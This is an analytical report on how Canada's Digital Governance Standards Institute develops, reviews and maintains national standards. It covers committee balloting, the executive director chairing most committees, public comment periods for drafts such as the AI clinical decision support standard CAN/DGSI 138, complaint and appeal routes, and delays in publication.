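The website's promise would be roughly accurate if every member could have joined the balloting group and voted but only 16 did, and inaccurate if the chair or the staff chose the 16. SCC's rules allow such a group because they count "voting members", but the Institute's own rules count "participants". The Institute should explain in the Directives how a committee forms the group and who may join.

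If all 16 members vote yes or no, five negative votes are enough to defeat a draft. The five producers could therefore block it by voting together, as could the five government representatives. Neither the three users nor the three general interest members could block it without votes from another group.

Outsiders cannot easily check who voted. SCC requires a National Standard to list either the names of the technical committee's members or how many members belong to each interest category. The Institute's template gives only the numbers for the balloting group.

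### The second-level review

After the technical committee approves a standard, SCC requires a compliance check. The secretariat of the Standards Policy Committee appoints a reviewer who took no part in developing the standard. If the reviewer finds that the standard does not comply, the secretariat sends the problem back to the technical committee to resolve. The Institute can publish the standard only after this review, and SCC requires it to keep evidence of the approval.

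The reviewer can be an Institute staff member who did not work on the standard. An internal review is probably adequate for finding a missing notice or a miscounted vote, but it is a weaker safeguard against a problem that involves the Institute's management.

### The executive director as chair

The Institute's May 2024 chart lists 20 technical committees. Darryl Kingston, the Institute's executive director, chaired 18 of them, including one disbanded committee. Nicole Goodman of Brock University chaired the committee on online voting, and Cherlene Tay chaired the committee on regulatory sandboxes. Of the 17 active committees that Kingston chaired, 13 had no vice-chair. The Institute does not appear to have published a newer chart, so these details may be out of date.

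The Directives allow the Standards Policy Committee to appoint staff as chairs, and SCC's rules on committees do not prohibit it. One good reason to appoint staff is that they have no product to sell, whereas a chair from a technology company may profit from particular wording. Another is that volunteers seem hard to find, since many vice-chair positions are vacant.

The executive director has a lot of authority over the process. They manage the staff, handle procedural complaints and are responsible for applying the Directives consistently. The Standards Policy Committee, which appoints the chairs, reports to the executive director. That committee's chair helps appoint the executive director, which provides some accountability in the other direction.

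A chair from outside the institute could object if the staff rushed a draft or handled comments badly. When the executive director is the chair, the committee's secretariat works for the person who is supposed to oversee it. The executive director also has an institutional interest in completing projects, especially those a sponsor has paid for.

The Directives require chairs to give up any position of their own on matters before the committee, which is useful but hard to enforce. The second-level review adds less protection here than it would under an outside chair, because the reviewer is appointed by the secretariat of a committee that reports to the executive director.

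The ballot is the strongest safeguard, because no chair can declare consensus when more than a quarter of the votes are negative. But the chair is responsible for the committee's composition and balance. If that includes choosing the balloting group, the executive director could influence both how the committee prepares a draft and who votes on it.

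## How can the public comment or object?

Anyone may join a technical committee for free, but few people affected by a standard will have time for the meetings. Those who don't can still follow a project, comment on the draft, comment again after publication, and complain.

### The notice of intent

SDOs post notices of intent on the Centralized Notification System, a public database that SCC runs. Each notice gives the project's number, title, scope and purpose, its subject codes and the SDO's contact details. The SDO must update the notice if the title or scope changes substantially. According to its 2017 program overview, SCC checks that a notice is complete but leaves its accuracy to the SDO. SCC's search page, *Notices of Intent*, states the same.

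The comment period on a notice is meant for other SDOs, which can use it to complain about duplication. Members of the public can write to the contact person to ask about joining the committee or to argue against the project, but SCC gives these letters no formal status.

### The work program and its stage codes

SCC requires every SDO to publish a work program at least every six months. The Institute updates its own monthly, which is more useful to someone waiting for a 60-day review to open. The program lists each project's committee, stage and review dates. SCC's guidance also recommends a target publication date, but the Institute's table has no column for one.

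The stages appear as four-digit codes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In ISO's *International harmonized stage codes*, the first two digits give the stage and the last two give the progress within it: 00 is registration, 20 the start of the main work, 60 its completion, and 99 a decision to proceed. The Digital Governance Standards Institute's program for July 2026 used these codes:

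| Code | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10.99 | Approval of a new project | CAN/DGSI 144 |
| 20.00 | Registration of the project with a committee | CAN/DGSI 134-1 and 134-2 |
| 20.20 | Start of work on a working draft | CAN/DGSI 103-4 |
| 20.60 | End of comments on the working draft | CAN/DGSI 143-1 |
| 30.00 | Registration of a committee draft | DGSI/WA 139 |
| 30.20 | Start of work on the committee draft | CAN/DGSI 133, 137 and 138 |
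| 40.00 | Registration of a draft for wider enquiry | DGSI 119-1 and 119-2 |
| 55.20 | Not an ISO code; probably the start of an approval step | CAN/DGSI 120 and 135 |
| 60.99 | Not an ISO code; publication | CAN/DGSI 100-8 and 104 |
| 90.92 | Decision to revise a published standard | CAN/DGSI 101 and 111-1 |

The codes do not reliably show whether the public can comment on a draft. The columns with the review dates are more reliable. SCC's program overview puts the notice of public review at stage 40, but the Institute lists drafts under review at 30.20, so anyone looking for stage 40 would miss them. A draft can also reach 30.20 weeks before its review opens. CAN/DGSI 138 reached that code on 25 June 2026, and its review opened on 5 August.

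### The rules for public review

Under SCC's 2025 requirements, the public must have at least 60 calendar days to review a draft, and the review must end before the technical committee's final approval. The SDO must announce the dates, explain how to obtain the draft, and promptly send a copy to anyone who asks. Under SCC's guidance, that copy should be in the official language the person requests.

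An SDO may shorten the review to 45 days if urgent safety, health or environmental problems arise or threaten to arise. It must notify affected stakeholders beforehand and send the draft electronically within 24 hours of a request.

The committee must consider every comment, wherever it comes from. The 2019 edition required a reply only on request, while the 2025 edition requires one "s'il y a lieu" (where appropriate), which leaves the committee a good deal of discretion. But if someone asks why a draft departs from an international standard, the reply must give the reasons.

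The committee must give reasons when it rejects a member's negative vote, but an outsider who makes the same objection might get no reply. Joining the committee is therefore worthwhile for anyone with a serious objection, if the committee lets them vote.

### How long the reviews last

The July 2026 program gives dates for eight reviews, some of them finished. The last column counts the days from opening to closing:

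| Document | Subject | Review | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAN/DGSI 100-8 | Where data is stored and who controls it | 28 Nov 2024 – 31 Jan 2025 | 64 |
| CAN/DGSI 120 | Biometrics | 7 Jan – 9 Mar 2026 | 61 |
| CAN/DGSI 135 | Digital capability of non-profits | 23 Apr – 22 Jun 2026 | 60 |
| CAN/DGSI 137 | Recognition of digital skills | 3 Jun – 2 Aug 2026 | 60 |
| CAN/DGSI 100-1 | Data security | 14 Jul – 14 Sep 2026 | 62 |
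| CAN/DGSI 133 | Consent to data sharing | 23 Jul – 21 Sep 2026 | 60 |
| CAN/DGSI 138 | AI in clinical decision support | 5 Aug – 5 Oct 2026 | 61 |
| DGSI/TS 140 | Data portability in open finance | 12 Aug – 28 Sep 2026 | 47 |

All seven drafts with the CAN prefix were open for public comment for at least 60 days. DGSI/TS 140 was open for 47, most likely because it is a technical specification, for which public comment is optional. The 2025 edition of SCC's requirements covers National Standards, adoptions of international documents and the consensus standards of SDOs, but not technical specifications. The exception for urgent safety, health or environmental problems is a less likely explanation, since DGSI/TS 140 is about data portability in finance.

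The Directives require a 60-day comment period for a "draft standard" but do not specify whether a technical specification counts as one. The Institute should state its minimum comment period for technical specifications, because a bank or a consumer group could reasonably expect the usual 60 days.

### The review of CAN/DGSI 138

CAN/DGSI 138 is a proposed standard for AI systems that help clinicians make decisions about patients. The Digital Governance Standards Institute's *DGSI Set to Begin Work on New National Standard* invited health care workers, AI developers, patient advocates, academics and others to take part. Work at that stage is typically in English, but the Institute offered to accommodate people who preferred French.

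The public review opened on 5 August 2026. The Digital Governance Standards Institute's announcement, *New National Standard Proposed to Improve Transparency and Accountability for AI* (2026), described the main requirements: summaries that show patients how AI contributed to a decision, human oversight, continued monitoring of the system's performance, and compatibility with Canadian digital health standards. The Institute promised that the technical committee would consider the feedback before finalising the text. It also thanked SCC for its support and Zarori, whose chief AI officer had promoted the project, for its expertise.

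Johnston (2026), in *Comment on draft standard for Patient-Visible and Accountable AI*, told members of a forum for patient advisers that they could comment by opening the standard's page on the Digital Governance Council's website and clicking the "Provide Comments" tab, which also leads to the draft. One member replied that they had commented and that more patients should. Another pointed out sections that patients might care about, including those on an identifier for each AI module, which they compared to a licence plate, and a record of the data used to train it.

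This exchange shows that some patients heard about the review, but three people on a forum are little evidence of how many commented. The review closed on 5 October, and the Institute does not appear to have announced an outcome since. According to Johnston, Technical Committee 2 would meet after the closing date to go through all the comments. The draft would then need the committee's final approval and the second-level review.

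### Voting while the review is open

The Digital Governance Standards Institute's Directives let a committee vote during the public review, but the committee cannot reach consensus until it has dealt with the comments.

These rules are compatible only if an early vote is provisional. The chair could collect votes in the second week of a review but could not declare the draft approved until the review closed and the committee answered or otherwise settled the comments.

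Early voting is still a bad idea because members who vote in the second week have not seen most of the public's comments, and the Directives do not require a new vote if the committee later changes the text. A draft could therefore pass with votes cast for an earlier version. The simplest fix would be to hold the ballot after the committee has dealt with the comments, or to repeat it after any technical change.

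The Institute may already do this in practice. The review of CAN/DGSI 135 closed on 22 June 2026, and the draft moved to code 55.20 on 5 August, about six weeks later. CAN/DGSI 120 reached that code five months after its review closed. If 55.20 marks the start of the ballot, both committees voted well after their reviews closed.

### Whether anyone can see the comments

The Institute does not appear to publish the comments it receives or the committee's responses, and neither SCC nor the Directives require it to. The committee's secretariat keeps minutes and records decisions, and the Institute stores its records permanently, so SCC's assessors can check how a committee handled a review. Outsiders have to ask for information about standards development, which SCC requires SDOs to provide within the limits of privacy law, but SCC does not specify whether this includes other people's comments.

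The weakest part of the public review is that commenters can't see why the committee accepted or rejected a change. They can only compare the draft with the published standard to see whether the text changed. If a hospital and a software vendor asked for opposite changes, the public would see only which request succeeded. Publishing a list of comments and responses, with names removed where necessary, would take the Institute little extra work, because the committee has to go through the comments anyway.

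### Complaints and appeals

Any stakeholder may complain in writing to the Institute's Standards Branch. The route depends on whether the complaint is technical or procedural.

A technical complaint, such as a claim that a security control is too weak, goes to the committee responsible for the standard, and the committee's decision is final. This makes some sense because the committee has the expertise, but it also means that the people who wrote a requirement judge the objections to it.

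A procedural complaint, such as one alleging that a review closed early or that a committee ignored comments, can go further:

1. The Standards Branch handles the complaint. The Directives set a limit of 60 calendar days for responding to a complaint.
2. The complainant has 30 calendar days from that decision to appeal in writing to the chair of the Standards Policy Committee. The chair may set up an independent panel of people who take no part in the Institute's standards work.
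3. The complainant has 90 calendar days to appeal the panel's final decision to SCC's vice-president for accreditation services.

The Directives describe the appeal to SCC as an appeal from the panel's decision, but the chair does not have to set up a panel. This leaves it unclear whether a complainant can appeal to SCC when the chair decides alone. SCC's 2025 edition largely closes this gap, because it makes SCC the last level of appeal on whether an SDO meets the accreditation criteria and allows anyone to take an SDO's final decision to SCC as a formal complaint. The Institute must comply with SCC's ruling on those criteria.

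The early steps are not very independent. Since the executive director has chaired most of the technical committees, a complaint about how a committee chair treated public comments could go to that chair's own employees. The Directives require staff to respect impartiality and conflicts of interest, which should mean the executive director steps aside, but they do not name a substitute. The Council's charter instead assigns procedural complaints to the Standards Policy Committee, which would be a better arrangement.

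SCC may not be fully independent either. It supported the development of CAN/DGSI 138, for example, and would hear any final appeal about it.

The Directives do not pause a project while a complaint is pending or set a deadline for the panel's decision, so the Institute could publish a standard before an appeal ends. An appeal that succeeds after publication could still matter, because SCC requires an SDO to withdraw any standard that does not comply with SCC's requirements and can suspend the accreditation of an SDO that breaks them.

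### Comments after publication and maintenance

People can comment on a published standard at any time, and the Institute passes their comments to the technical committee. It also invites comments when it reviews a standard. The Institute's *Shaping the Language of Health Data* (2025) gave the public 90 days, until 27 November 2025, to suggest changes to CAN/DGSI 116, a lexicon of health data terms. Lexpert's *Digital Governance Standards Institute amends national standard for shared language* reported on a revised edition, which probably came out of that review.

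A committee that reviews a standard can issue a new edition, amend it, reaffirm it without technical change or withdraw it. A new edition must meet all of SCC's requirements, including public review. For amendments and reaffirmations, SCC lists the clauses that apply. The list includes those on the notice of intent, balanced interests and the committee's vote, but not public review.

This omission matters because an amendment can change what a standard requires. The Digital Governance Standards Institute's *Revised National Standard Strengthens Trust, Consent, and Secure Data Exchange* announced Edition 1.2 of CAN/DGSI 103-2, which changed three clauses to strengthen the rules on access to health data and consent to its use. If the Institute treated these changes as an amendment, SCC's list would not have required it to consult the public on the new wording. The notice of intent may be the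 only warning of such a change, so organisations that rely on a standard have reason to watch for these notices.

The Digital Governance Standards Institute promises on its website to review every standard annually. But it set a two-year review for CAN/DGSI 103-0, its code of practice on digital identity, and the Directives allow a review cycle of up to five years from publication.

SCC's 2025 rule is looser than any of these. An SDO must issue a notice of intent within five years of publication and then schedule the reaffirmation, amendment, new edition or withdrawal within another three. A standard could therefore go about eight years without an update. SCC has separate rules for standards under continuous maintenance, where the SDO makes technical changes as needed, and for stabilised standards, which cover proven technology unrelated to health and safety.

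The Institute's promise of annual review is hard to reconcile with a two-year cycle, which would be unnecessary if it fully reviewed every standard each year. The July 2026 program listed only six documents under maintenance, out of a catalogue of more than 30. The Institute may make a brief annual check that the program doesn't list, but the review schedule that SCC requires in the opening pages of each National Standard is a safer guide for users.

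### Months or years?

The public review of CAN/DGSI 100-8 closed on 31 January 2025, and the work program lists the standard's publication date as 8 July 2026, more than 17 months later, although the Institute says its process takes months rather than years.

The 2026 publication of 100-8 is probably a new edition, because the August 2024 catalogue already listed the standard as published, though the work program does not give an edition number. The catalogue also listed CAN/DGSI 120, which later went through public review as a standard under maintenance. A new edition would make the delay look worse, because revising a standard should usually take less time than writing one.

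Other projects are also slow. By August 2026, CAN/DGSI 103-4, on digital wallets, had been at the working-draft stage for 14 months. CAN/DGSI 134-1 and 134-2, on digital road intersections, had been at code 20.00 since 24 June 2025, which suggests that work on a first draft had not begun. These projects had therefore probably passed the Directives' 12-month limit and needed a new notice of intent.
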